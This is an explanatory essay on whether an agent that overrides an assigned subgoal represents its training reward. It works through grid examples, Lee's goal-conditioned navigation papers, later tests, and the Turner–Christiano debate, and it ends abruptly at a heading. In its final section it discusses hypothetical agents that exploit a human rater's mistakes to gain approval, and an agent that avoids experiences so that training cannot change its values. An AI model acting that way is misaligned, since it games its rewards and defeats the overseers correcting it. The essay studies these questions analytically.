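# Does overriding a subgoal show that an agent represents its training reward?

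## Subgoals, training reward and the question an override raises

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a numerical score measures how well it did, and a learning rule adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Users can also give some of these agents a subgoal, an intermediate goal to reach on the way to the final one.

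Suppose an agent moves one square at a time on a grid. It starts eight squares west of a target square, and over thousands of practice runs it earns 30 points for reaching the target and nothing for anything else. An experimenter then instructs it to visit a square three rows north of the direct path to the target before it finishes. The agent walks eight steps due east to the target without visiting the northern square.

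Observers tend to say that such an agent overrode the subgoal in favor of its terminal objective, meaning the result it pursues for its own sake. Lee (2022) trained agents on grids much like this one and writes in *A Fully Controllable Agent in the Path Planning using Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that an agent "can ignore the sub-goals" when they get in the way of the final goal. The straight walk is a simplification. In an earlier paper on user-defined subgoals, Lee (2022) reported an agent that missed its first subgoal, tried for the next one and then reached the target.

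The grid experiment is a conflict test, in which following the given subgoal works against reaching the rewarded outcome, here by delaying it. "Override" will refer only to the behavior of abandoning the subgoal and proceeding to the rewarded outcome. Whether anything inside the agent represents the reward it was trained on is a separate question, and it is surprisingly hard to answer by observing the agent's movements.

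### The vocabulary, on one small grid

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their standard reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define a policy as a mapping from the situations an agent perceives to the actions it takes. On the grid, the policy might assign a 97 percent chance to stepping east from the starting square and 1 percent to each other direction. In most current agents, a neural network computes these chances. Sutton and Barto add that the policy alone is enough to determine behavior, so the explanation for the override must lie in the policy and its input.

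The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each event, 30 for stepping onto the target and 0 for anything else. The reward signal is the stream of numbers this rule produces as the agent moves. For the direct walk, the signal is seven zeros and then a 30. When the learning rule uses those numbers to change the agent's parameters, they are the training reward.

The return is the total reward from some moment onward. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. In Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a reward that arrives k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. With γ at 0.95, the direct walk takes eight steps and returns 30 × 0.95⁷, or about 20.95. Going by way of the northern square takes fourteen steps and returns 30 × 0.95¹³, or about 15.40, so the training reward favors the direct walk. With γ at 1, both routes return exactly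 30 and the reward favors neither. Sutton and Barto give an exercise in which a maze robot gets 1 point for escaping and nothing otherwise, without discounting. The robot shows no improvement, because a slow escape returns as much as a fast one.

A value function gives the expected return from each square under a given policy. For a policy that always steps east along the row, the value is 20.95 at the start, 28.5 when the target is two steps away and 30 next to the target.

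Actor-critic training learns two things side by side: the policy (the actor) and an estimate of the value function (the critic). After each step the learning rule computes an error,

δ = reward + γ × (estimated value of the new square) − (estimated value of the old square).

A positive error makes the last action more probable in that square and raises the critic's estimate for the square. Suppose all the critic's estimates start at zero. The first time the agent steps onto the target, the error is 30, so stepping east from the neighboring square becomes more likely. Over many runs, the critic's estimate for that neighboring square climbs toward 30. A step into it then produces an error of 0.95 × 30, or 28.5, even though the step earns no reward. Credit spreads back along the row in this way until the agent heads east from the start. Lee's agents used a variant that compares the whole return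 R with the critic's estimate V and keeps only positive differences, so an action becomes more probable only when the return exceeds that estimate.

After training, the actor alone picks the moves, and the number 30 is never one of its inputs. In the ordinary setup, that number affected the agent only by raising or lowering its parameters.

Sutton and Barto describe reward in two ways within a single paragraph of *Introduction*. They call maximizing total reward the agent's "sole objective", and they call the reward signal the primary basis for altering the policy, which describes a mechanism. The "sole objective" phrase is fine as a statement of the problem the designer has posed, but it is easily mistaken for a description of what happens in the finished policy. The same chapter warns that failing to separate reinforcement learning problems from the methods for solving them causes many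 confusions, and talk of an agent's objective may well be one of them.

### How a subgoal reaches the policy

The crude way to get an agent to the northern square is to reward it for going there. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when this loses the game. A fixed reward would also keep the agent pursuing the same subgoal, when the user wants to choose a new one each time.

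Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gets around this by making the goal an input. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Schmidhuber and Huber in 1990 and 1991, who fed their system extra input patterns that encoded which task to carry out next. In the modern form, described in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the designer joins a goal vector g to the agent's observation, and the reward function depends on the goal as well as on the situation and the action. The agent then draws its action from π(a | s, g) instead of π(a | s), where s is the current situation. Lee did this by appending the subgoal's coordinates to the agent's own. If the agent is in column 1, row 4, and the northern square is in column 5, row 7, the network receives the numbers 1, 4, 5, 7, of which the last two are the subgoal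 signal.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) builds on the fact that the commanded goal has no effect on how the environment responds to actions. The goal signal can therefore alter behavior only through the policy's parameters, which give it no meaning at the start of training. Training has to connect the numbers 5 and 7 with moves that lead to column 5, row 7 of the grid.

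A common way to make that connection is relabeling, which *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) describes for Hindsight Experience Replay. Suppose the agent sets out for column 5, row 7, and ends up at column 5, row 2. The training procedure replaces the original goal with the square the agent reached and recomputes the rewards, which turns a failed run toward one square into a successful run toward another. This is efficient, but it teaches the policy only about squares that some run has visited. If practice runs kept close to row 4, the policy has had no training on the signal for row 7, and its response to that signal at test time depends on how the network generalizes.

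Whether an override earns more training reward also depends on any reward for following the signal. Suppose training also gave a bonus of b points for visiting whichever square the signal named. On the detour, the agent reaches the northern square on its seventh step, so the bonus adds b × 0.95⁶, about 0.735b, to the return. The detour beats the direct walk only if b exceeds roughly 7.55. An agent that overrides the signal and walks straight to the target takes the same eight steps whether the bonus is 5 or 10. With a bonus of 5, it earns more training reward than it would by obeying the signal. With a bonus of 10, it earns less, about 20.95 against 22.75 for the detour.

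### What "terminal objective" can refer to

"Training reward" can mean the reward number, the rewarded outcome, or whatever the trained policy actually pursues. All three coincide on the practice grid, so people switch between these meanings without noticing.

Suppose the experimenter changes the scoring so that an empty square in the south yields 30 and the target yields nothing, and the agent has information about the change. An agent that pursues the reward number goes south, while one that pursues the rewarded outcome still goes to the target. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained agents will not in general pursue reward itself, and it uses this kind of choice to define a "reward optimizer". Such an agent reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Turner's example is a choice between receiving the reward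 of pizza without eating any and eating the pizza without the reward.

The policy may pursue neither. Turner points out that if the target is also the only red square on the grid, training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red things. The policy could be heading for red, or for the east end of the row. It could also have no objective and only a collection of tendencies to step east from each square along row 4, which would be enough to produce the whole walk.

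Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing a cumulative sum of reward. This does not settle which of these possibilities holds. The hypothesis may well help a designer decide how to specify a task, but anyone who reads it as a claim about the inside of a finished policy is assuming the answer.

### Five explanations of the same walk

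Any of the following would produce the override on the grid:

1. The policy represents reward, and it picks the route that it predicts will bring the larger total.
2. The policy represents the rewarded outcome, and it picks steps because they lead to the target square.
3. The agent follows cached values, stored estimates of how much reward followed each square or move, with no record that the target was the source.
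4. The agent runs a habit: the sight of each square on the row triggers a step east, whatever the target is now worth.
5. The policy never learned to use the subgoal signal, so the two extra numbers arrive at the input and make no difference.

Some of these explanations are compatible. If the policy never learned to use the signal, that explains why it neglects the northern square but not why it ends up at the target instead of in a corner, so this explanation needs one of the other four as well. An agent that represents the target may have compared the two routes and rejected the detour, or it may have processed nothing about the detour. It overrode the subgoal in the everyday sense, in which one consideration outweighs another, only if it made that comparison.

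Cached values and habits are similar, but a cached value is a quantity, so an agent can compare the values of two squares and move toward the higher one, whereas a habit includes no quantity to compare. The distinction is less clear in actor-critic agents, because the critic stores the value estimates while the actor, which chooses the moves, keeps only the action tendencies that those estimates shaped. In theory, this makes the actor closer to habit. But a large network may compute a lot between its input and output, including something like a plan, and nothing in the training rule prevents this. Distinguishing these explanations requires further tests, such as changing what the target is worth and observing the agent before it can relearn the walk.

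### Information present and information used

Saying that a network "represents" something can mean only that the information is present in it. Researchers often look for that information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from the network's internal activity. On the grid, this sense of "represents" is too easy to satisfy. The target is in column 9, so its distance along the row is 9 minus the agent's column number, which is one of the inputs. A probe could recover this distance from the raw input of an untrained network. The same problem arises for reward, because an actor-critic agent includes a critic whose only function is to predict reward. If presence were enough, such an agent would represent its training reward by construction, and a conflict test would be unnecessary.

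The stronger meaning requires the agent to use the information to choose its actions, so that changing the information changes the actions to match. If we edit whatever inside the network encodes the target's location so that it indicates row 1, the agent should walk to row 1. A change in behavior isn't enough, because random damage to a network also changes what it does. The same standard applies to the subgoal signal, which is present by design in every goal-conditioned agent. Lee varied the subgoal's coordinates while the agent stood at its starting point, and found that the agent was more likely to step left the farther left the subgoal was. That is decent evidence that this policy used the signal, at least from that square.

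From here on, "represents" has the stronger meaning, so a represented goal is information about an outcome that the agent uses in this way. Cached values guide action but don't meet this definition, because they contain no record of which outcome produced them. Turner's reward optimizer need not meet it either, because he defines the term by the agent's choices and allows that an agent could qualify without explicitly representing reward.

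By this standard, the agent's walk on the grid is weak evidence that it represents its training reward. The experimenter changed only the subgoal signal, and the agent's actions stayed the same. This is evidence that the policy did not use the signal on that run. But the experimenter did not change the target's location or value, which a represented goal would have to contain.

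## Navigation experiments in which agents skipped assigned subgoals

GyeongTaek Lee's two 2022 papers report early experiments on subgoals that a user chooses after training has ended. Lee, then in the industrial engineering department at Rutgers University, wanted users to be able to change a trained agent's route by naming points to pass through, as a driver who hears about a traffic jam takes another road to the same place. Lee treated skipped subgoals as failures of this control. Lee was not trying to find out what the agents were pursuing, and the tests lack several things needed to do so.

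### How memory editing works

Lee's agents learn partly from a replay memory, a store of past moves that the learning rule samples repeatedly. Each entry normally holds the agent's position, the action it took and the return that followed. Memory editing, which Lee introduced in the first paper, adds altered copies of these entries. Each copy records a place the agent merely passed through as one it had been told to reach. This resembles the relabeling in Hindsight Experience Replay, but that method uses subgoals to speed up learning, while Lee wanted the trained agent to respond to them.

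When a practice run ends, the program stores the unaltered moves in the main replay memory and then decides whether to edit the run. Lee set a 10 percent chance of editing, and the program also edited runs whose total reward was in the top 1 percent of the last 1,000. For an edited run, the program draws an interval, between 5 and 100 steps on the open grid, and cuts the run into pieces of that length. If the run lasted 500 steps and the interval is 100, the agent's position at step 100 becomes the subgoal for the 99 positions before it, and the program treats the later pieces in the same way. It appends the subgoal's coordinates to the agent's own, attaches an extra reward and puts the edited copies in a second replay memory.

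On the small grid with the target in column 9, the program might cut a direct walk along row 4 after four steps. The first entry then changes from (1, 4) to (1, 4, 5, 4), but the action is still a step east. The policy can learn from this copy that stepping east is a good move when the signal points to column 5.

The learning rule trains the policy on the main memory and sometimes on the second. Lee raised the probability of subgoal training from 0.001 at the start to 0.5 at the end, because too much early on could trap the agent in a poor policy. A separate value network selects the edited entries worth learning from, but a single policy network learns from both memories. During practice, the program also occasionally gives the agent a random subgoal, which sends it to places it would otherwise miss.

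Every subgoal in the second memory is a place the agent had already reached. The program also favors high-scoring runs, which on these tasks are mostly runs that got to the target. The route to the subgoal and the route to the target are therefore largely the same in the training data, so a policy could fit most of these entries while making little use of the signal. The entries also don't train the agent to leave a good route and come back to it.

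The extra reward for reaching subgoals also complicates the claim that an agent chose its training reward over the subgoal, because it was part of the training reward. Whether skipping a subgoal left the agent with less reward depends on the size of the extra reward, as it did with the bonus on the small grid.

### The open grid and the key-door task

In Lee's first environment, the agent moved left, right, up or down on an open grid. The reward was zero except when the agent reached the target or left the grid. Lee trained agents for 50,000 runs and repeated the experiment ten times. Within 5,000 runs, the agents learned to reach the target whether or not they also trained on subgoals. By the last 10,000 runs, agents without subgoal training had settled into similar paths, while agents with it covered a wider area.

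In the tests, Lee placed various arrangements of subgoals between the start and the target, and the agents passed through nearly all of the subgoals. The failures came when the subgoals required the agent to zigzag or go back a long way. In the plotted cases, the agent misses a subgoal, moves toward the next one and ends at the target. These routes come closest to the override that observers describe.

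The second environment was harder. It had four stages, each with its own walls, starting point, key, penalty square and door. The agent earned 10 points for the key and 20 for the door, and lost 10 on the penalty square. It had to collect the key before it could go on to the next stage. With subgoal training, the agent cleared all four stages in 5 of 10 training runs. The same algorithm without subgoal training did so in 1 of 10 runs, and three other replay-based algorithms never got past the second stage.

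The 5-to-1 result measures how well the agents learned the task, not how obedient they were. Lee's explanation is that subgoal training helped indirectly by making them explore more. The sample is also small. If subgoal training made no difference and six of the twenty training runs were going to succeed anyway, at least five of the six would be in the subgoal group by chance about 7 percent of the time.

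Lee then gave the trained agent two subgoals in each stage, with the key as a third. The agent reached most of them and went on to the door, but it no longer took the nearly shortest routes that an agent without subgoals took. It sometimes ignored a subgoal or walked over the penalty square.

### Reversed routes and a separate network

Agents trained with the first method could mostly reach only subgoals in places they had already visited. In the second paper, Lee tried to remove this limit with "bi-directional" memory editing, in which the program also produces the reverse of each recorded route. For example, it turns a walk from column 1 to column 5 into a walk from column 5 to column 1 by reversing the order and direction of the steps. The agent can then train on moving away from the target as well as toward it, without discovering the return route by chance.

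Lee also trained the subgoals in a separate network from the policy network for the final goal. In the first paper, one set of parameters produced both the practiced route to the target and the response to the subgoal signal, so training on one could disturb the other. Separating the networks reduces that interference, but it also makes it harder to say what "the agent's objective" is, because two networks with different training now contribute to the agent's behavior.

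The second paper covers 26 test scenarios. Lee removed the reward for leaving the open grid, so the agent was now rewarded only at the target. Lee also reused the key-door task, again with a separate reward for the key. *A Controllable Agent by Subgoals in Path Planning Using Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Kim, 2023), which appears to be the journal version, reports that the agent reached places it had never visited in training and could complete a round trip. These claims describe what the agent can do when control works. In the second 2022 paper, Lee also remarks that agents can ignore subgoals that get in the way of the final goal.

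### Lee's other explanations

That remark suggests that the agent ranked two goals and chose the more important one. Lee's first paper gives other explanations for the same kind of failure.

One possible explanation is that the agent lacked practice. Lee writes that the agent's task in the zigzag cases was to reach the target, that it had not trained on such subgoals, and that it therefore "does not need to zig-zag or go back a long way." This sentence combines two explanations that lead to different predictions. More practice on detours should fix the problem if the agent never learned to make the turn, but should make little difference if the agent skips detours because they don't serve its task, at least as long as the practice leaves the rewards unchanged.

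Lee explains the failures near the key differently, suggesting that the agent was probably "confused" about whether to go to the subgoal, the key or the door. The stages were small, so all three could lie within a few steps of each other, and the agent had little room to change direction. In non-psychological terms, a single policy network had learned to step toward the key, toward the door and toward whatever the signal indicated, and in a cramped space these tendencies gave conflicting probabilities for the next move. The agent might then miss a subgoal without any part of the network having compared the subgoal with the door.

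The agent's behavior at the penalty square supports this reading. Crossing the square lost the agent 10 points, as much as the key was worth, yet it crossed more readily with subgoals than without them. An agent that set subgoals aside whenever they reduced its reward should have avoided the square. This agent may even have crossed it because it was following the subgoal signal too closely.

### Does the final goal explain the skipped subgoals?

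If Lee's agents represented the target and skipped subgoals to reach it, the skipping should depend on where the target is and how long the detour is. Several details in the papers fit this prediction poorly, or fit other explanations just as well.

The most useful detail comes from agents that Lee trained only on forward routes. When the subgoals lay to the right, these agents went left. We can't conclude much from this alone, because left was presumably the direction of their practice routes, and an agent would go left whether it was seeking the target or repeating a practiced movement. Agents trained with the full method, which included reversed routes, could turn back and make round trips, although they were still rewarded for reaching the target. If a preference for the target had caused the skipping, it is not obvious why practicing reversed routes would stop it. A lack of skill explains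 the change more directly. But the edited routes also added reward for subgoals, so they may have changed what the agent preferred as well as what it could do.

The tester's actions account for another part of the pattern. In the first paper, the tester gave the agent the subgoal nearest to its current position, then supplied the nearest unused one once the agent had reached or passed the first. In the second paper, the tester also replaced missed subgoals with the next one. After a replacement, the missed subgoal was no longer part of the agent's input, so an agent that moved on was following its current instruction. The plotted routes therefore show disobedience, at most, during the few steps before the tester replaced the subgoal.

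In Lee's second paper, the agent also received the final target as a subgoal. An agent that had no tendency to seek the target, and only walked toward whatever coordinates it received, might miss the first subgoal, reach the second, and then walk to the target once it received the target's coordinates. The drawn route would look like an override in favor of the final goal, even though the agent had been responding to the subgoal signal all along.

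One of the failed runs in the first paper came close to producing such an agent. The agent in that run never reached the target during training, so it never earned the target's reward and had no opportunity to learn to value the target. Lee tested it with subgoals anyway, and it went from one to the next until it arrived at the target or near it (Lee's descriptions differ on how near). Arriving at the target after a series of subgoals therefore cannot show that an agent learned to value the target.

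The key-door task has a similar problem. An agent that skips a subgoal and heads for the key might do so because the key opens the door, a step toward the final goal, or because the key itself earned 10 points. The agent would have learned to approach the key for those points even if it had never reached the door. In the first paper, the key was also the third subgoal, so the agent may just have been following the signal. The second paper mentions a larger reward near the key, which gives the agent another reason to go there unrelated to the door.

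The details that distinguish the explanations, mainly the effect of backward practice and the walks over the penalty square, favor missing skill and interference. They don't rule out a represented target, since an agent with one could reasonably have refused a long detour on the open grid.

### What Lee did not measure

Neither paper gives an override rate. To calculate one, an experimenter would count the trials in which the agent missed the assigned subgoal and then reached the target, and divide by all trials in which the subgoal and target conflicted. Lee's plotted routes show that the behavior occurs, but not how often, so the remark that agents "can" ignore subgoals is suitably cautious.

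The papers also lack matched trials without conflict. A subgoal seven steps away that requires turning back should be compared with one seven steps away on the direct route, using the same agent and starting square. If the agent missed both equally often, the conflict would not explain the misses. The first paper comes closest to this comparison with a test that varied the subgoal's coordinates at the starting point. But Lee adds that the signal usually had its effect in areas the agent had visited. Outside those areas, an agent may skip a subgoal because the signal no longer affects its moves.

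Lee also never changed the target's location or reward, so an agent heading for a valued outcome would have behaved the same way as an agent repeating an old route.

### Later tests, 2024 to 2026

Later work fills some of these gaps, though mostly in agents that differ from Lee's in important ways. Studies of subgoal-conditioned navigation tend to report how often the agent succeeds rather than how often it overrides an assigned subgoal.

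*A Fully Controllable UAV Using Curriculum Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from Lee's group, studies the same problem with a simulated aircraft in an area of 100 by 200 kilometers. The agent earned 20 points for reaching its goal and lost points for leaving the area, running out of fuel or taking extra time. These rewards were the same for subgoals and the final goal. In the tests, the aircraft had to come within 2 kilometers of each of three or four subgoals. The researchers compared agents that had only basic training with agents that had gone through a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult flights that taught them to turn around.

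On missions that ended near the starting point, agents with only basic training kept flying straight when the next subgoal required a turn of more than 90 degrees. They completed none of the missions. After the full curriculum, agents succeeded 92 percent of the time on the easier pair of missions and 77 percent of the time on the harder pair.

The straight flight was almost certainly not another override, though it could look like one on a plot. The final goal lay behind the aircraft, so flying on took the agent away from both goals. The agent's input was its heading, pitch and bank angles and the distance and angle to the current goal, but not its absolute position. While a subgoal was current, the network had no information about where the final goal was. The researchers had also chosen final goals that the agent had not visited in training, so it could hardly have skipped the subgoal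 to reach one. The agents flew straight because they couldn't turn, and practice in turning removed most of the failures. The remaining failures can't be used to calculate an override rate, because a failed mission might have ended at the final goal, outside the area or with an empty tank.

In matched trials, *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three trained policies that steer a simulated point mass, each on 20,000 pairs of starting points and goals. For each pair, it replaced the final goal in the policy's input with a waypoint, either the midpoint of a shortest route or a point equally far from the start but off the route. It then measured the cosine of the angle between the policy's action given the waypoint and its action given the final goal, which is 1 when the two actions point the same way and 0 when they are at right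 angles. The average was 0.789 for waypoints on the route and −0.072 for waypoints off it.

These policies responded to the waypoint. If they had kept going toward the final goal, the second figure would also have been close to 1. The waypoint had replaced the final goal in the input, so the policies had no competing instruction. The first figure matters more for interpreting Lee's results. When a subgoal lies on the way, an agent makes much the same moves whether it follows the subgoal or ignores it, so success on such subgoals is weak evidence about whether the agent was using the signal. Lee's high success rate on the open grid may include many such cases.

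In some systems, designers want the agent to depart from the route it receives. *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that takes a reference path as input but gets no reward for staying on it. Its reward depends on the goal and includes a bonus for shortcuts, which the designers detect as a sudden jump in the agent's progress along the path. Because training rewarded leaving the path, any of the usual mechanisms, including habit, could have produced that behavior. An observer who knew only that the agent had a path and abandoned it might still call this an override.

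The highest rates come from a related problem without subgoals, in which robot arms are given written instructions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They kept each simulated scene the same and changed only which object the instruction named. The new object was visible and within reach, and the training data included handling it. But depending on the policy, the arm went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0 percent. With the original instruction, the policies had completed at least 98 percent of their tasks.

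Lee's experiments lacked this kind of comparison, which yields a rate. It also shows that a high rate is little evidence that an agent represents reward. These policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they had no training reward to represent. The researchers attribute the behavior to the training data, which paired each scene with one task, so that the scene alone was enough to cue the usual movement. The policies had at least partly registered the words. One of them, π0.5, completed the original task in 98.2 percent of trials with the original instruction and in 69.5 percent after the instruction changed. The new instruction disturbed its behavior considerably but seldom redirected it to the right object.

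The LIBERO-CF benchmark, from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), has 50 tasks that give robot policies unfamiliar instructions in familiar scenes. One of its measures records whether the gripper touches the named object, whether or not the robot then completes the task. This distinguishes a robot that touches the right object and drops it from one that never approaches it. Lee's plots don't separate these two kinds of failure. An equivalent measure on Lee's grid would record whether an agent that missed the subgoal had turned toward it at all.

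Another way to test for competition is to remove the competing goal and change nothing else. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, did this with language models that choose actions in a simulated household. In a typical case, the model stands at a table with a cold mug and has to put a heated mug there. Placing the mug is the easier subgoal, but heating has to come first. The researchers collected 116 such situations and asked for the next action twice, once with the full goal and once with the placement part deleted. With the full goal, the model JEV assigned 63.8 percent of its probability to placing the mug at once and 14.6 percent to actions that led toward the required change, such as heating. After the deletion, these figures were 2.5 and 77.6 percent. The model could identify the required step, so in this case its errors came from the competing subgoal rather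 than a lack of knowledge.

The same deletion would be difficult in Lee's first experiment. The household goal is a line of text that a researcher can edit, but any tendency of Lee's agent to head for the target came from parameters shaped by thousands of rewarded runs. The closest substitute is a second agent that trained on subgoals but never earned the target's reward. Lee had one by accident, from the run in which the agent never found the target. Giving that agent and a successful one the same awkward subgoals from the same squares would have shown whether learning the target made skipping more common.

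## Whether training on reward makes reward the thing a policy pursues

If Lee had made that comparison and found that the agent that had earned the target's reward skipped more subgoals than the one that never had, this would suggest that the reward helped cause the skipping. The stronger conclusion that the agent skipped subgoals in order to get the reward requires a further assumption about what reinforcement learning puts into a policy. Alex Turner argued against this assumption in his 2022 essay, and much of the debate since then has been about which algorithms his conclusion covers.

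### What the update does with a reward

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the basic policy-gradient method, and the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a refinement of it. Write θ for the policy's parameters and J for its expected return. The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the expected return fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

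Here τ is one complete run, R(τ) is its return, and aₜ and sₜ are the action and situation at step t. E is an average over the runs that the current policy produces. A program can't compute that average exactly, so it samples some runs and, for each one, changes the parameters by a small step of size α:

θ ← θ + α × R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that would most increase the probability of the action the agent took in that situation. It depends on the policy, the situation and the action, but not on the reward. The sum adds these directions over every step of the run. The reward enters only through R(τ), a single number that multiplies the sum. A positive return makes the run's actions more probable, a negative return makes them less probable, and a return of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

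On the small grid, suppose an untrained policy gives each of the four moves a 25 percent chance at the starting square. It keeps one score per move and computes each move's chance by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of all four exponentials. For a step east, the gradient term is 0.75 for the east score and −0.25 for each of the others. If the agent completes the direct walk, with a return of 20.95, and α is 0.01, the first step of that walk raises the east score by about 0.157 and lowers the other three by about 0.052 each. This raises the chance of stepping east from the start from 25 to about 29 percent, and the program can then discard the return.

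The source of the reward makes no difference to this calculation. An experimenter who typed in 30 by hand whenever the agent reached the target would produce the same policy as an automatic scoring rule. The scale makes no difference either, provided α changes to match. With a reward of 300 and an α of 0.001, the same random choices would produce exactly the same parameters at every stage of training. The finished policy therefore can't contain a record of whether the target was worth 30 points or 300. It could still contain the information that the target is the rewarded square, since that is true in both cases.

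Designers can also make past rewards part of the network's input, and some do. But nothing in the policy-gradient update requires it.

### Methods that choose by predicted reward

Other algorithms use predictions of reward when the agent acts. In Q-learning, the agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows each action in each situation, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

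Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

After enough practice on the small grid, the agent's estimates at the starting square are 20.95 for going east and 18.91 for going north, because a step north makes the trip two steps longer. The agent goes east because that estimate is higher. In this sense it chooses by predicted reward, which the actor in an actor-critic agent does not have to do. But the estimates are cached, so if the experimenter makes the target worthless, the estimate for east stays at 20.95 and the agent keeps walking to the target until experience lowers the estimate.

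A planner with an explicit reward model, by contrast, uses one model to predict where each action leads and another to predict the reward there. Before moving, it tries out sequences of actions in the models and picks the one with the highest predicted total reward. If the experimenter edits the reward model so that it predicts a reward of 30 for the southern square and none for the target, the planner goes south on its next run without any new practice. This is the clearest case of an algorithm that chooses actions to maximize reward, or at least an estimate of it.

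These differences are easy to miss because textbooks describe all these methods as ways of maximizing reward. Convergence theorems also prove that certain algorithms end up with a policy that earns the highest possible return. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against relying on these theorems, using the example of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that met the theorems' conditions would eventually send you there to take it. The conditions fail in the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

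This reply is weaker on a grid, where an agent can try every move from every square thousands of times. But a convergence theorem describes which actions the final policy takes, not why it takes them.

### Turner's argument

The essay claims that reward's function in training is to change the agent, so reward should not be understood as a statement of how good an outcome is. Its other claim, which matters more for overrides, is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward for its own sake as their main aim.

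Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing information about the trash and the can then, so the updates strengthen the computations that get trash into cans. Later the robot learns that the button triggers the updates. It could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because the training has not strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of button presses, and pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up trash.

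One could object that an early version of the robot might happen to process something like "this will bring reward", and that the update would then strengthen it. Turner replies that, in a room with blue walls, the robot might equally process "this will lead to a blue wall", so there is no reason to expect the first thought rather than the second. This seems right for a small network on a grid, which has no special reason to contain either idea. The reply is weaker for an agent that already has a concept of reward when its training begins.

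Selection for a quantity doesn't always produce something that pursues that quantity. People who hold the opposing view often argue that because training keeps the parameters that score well, it ought to produce agents that try to score well. Turner replies that evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly how many copies of their genes they pass on, directly and through relatives), yet people do not spend their lives trying to maximize it. His point about red squares is a more concrete version of the same reply.

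The evolution analogy can refute a general rule, since one counterexample is enough, but it can't show how often the rule fails. Turner acknowledges this, and writes that the selection argument would be too weak on its own even if reinforcement learning did produce reward optimizers.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. "Model-free" means the agent has no built-in model of where its actions lead. Lee's actor-critic agents are also model-free, so the argument applies to them fairly directly. Turner still thinks the main lesson extends to other methods, which is the point most of his critics dispute.

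### Reward optimizers that don't represent reward

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably picks reward over completing the task, so an agent can meet this definition without representing reward or searching for ways to get it.

Suppose a lamp lights up over whichever square on the grid currently gives reward, and training has produced a policy that walks toward the lamp. When the experimenter moves the reward to the empty southern square, the lamp moves too, and the agent goes south. The agent passes Turner's test as long as the lamp works, but it needs only a tendency to approach light.

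Conversely, an agent could represent reward and use it in some of its choices without being a reward optimizer, because it cares more about completing the task. Turner expects something like this in generally intelligent agents, with reward as a secondary and relatively weak motive. He also concedes in a footnote that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward for his view if pleasure is the human equivalent of reward, though he doubts the two are quite the same.

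Whether an agent is a reward optimizer and whether it represents reward are separate questions, and we can't answer either from an override alone. In Lee's tests, the agent that skipped a subgoal and walked to the target both completed the task and received the reward. Applying Turner's definition requires a test in which the agent can get only one of the two.

### Christiano: seeking reward scores higher

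Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human ratings, replied in a comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, should then favor the first policy.

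Suppose a human rater misjudges 5 tasks in every 100, approving a wrong answer and rejecting the right one. A policy that always does the task correctly gets 95 approvals, while one that predicts the rater's verdict can get 100. Those five cases push the parameters toward predicting the rater. Christiano argues that reward and task completion differ like this all the time unless designers take extraordinary care, so the agent doesn't need a rare opportunity to learn the difference. He also asked why Turner's reasoning wouldn't equally imply that language models can't learn to process the meaning of words, since they start with crude statistical associations and training still gets them to do it.

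Turner answered that a higher score is a reason to expect a result, not a description of how training would produce it. Reinforcement learning updates an agent only on the experiences it has, and the agent influences what those are. He gave the example of an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, worth 1 point each, and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If the agent can predict that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it can stay out of the maze and prevent the update.

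The AI researcher Jacob Cannell found this combination bizarre. He thought an agent that can predict how rewards will change its parameters can presumably predict the rewards too, and that any sensible agent of that kind would go for the blueberry. Turner replied that people recognized vices as self-reinforcing, and avoided them, long before they knew anything about reward circuits in the brain.

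I wouldn't put much weight on the blueberry either way, because it doesn't answer Christiano's main case. The rater's mistakes occur in ordinary practice, and an agent can't avoid them by staying out of a maze. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI systems might work, replied more usefully in the same discussion that a higher score favors a policy only if other things are equal, which they may not be. For example, training methods often penalize complicated solutions, which could favor a simpler policy that earns slightly less.

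Christiano's objection requires that the agent can predict reward separately from the task and that training includes cases where the two differ. The second condition fails on the small grid because reward arrives exactly when the agent reaches the target. A target seeker and a reward seeker therefore get the same return, and the gradient doesn't favor either. The objection is much stronger for large models that learn from fallible ratings than for the agents in Lee's experiments.

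### Gwern: many algorithms do optimize reward

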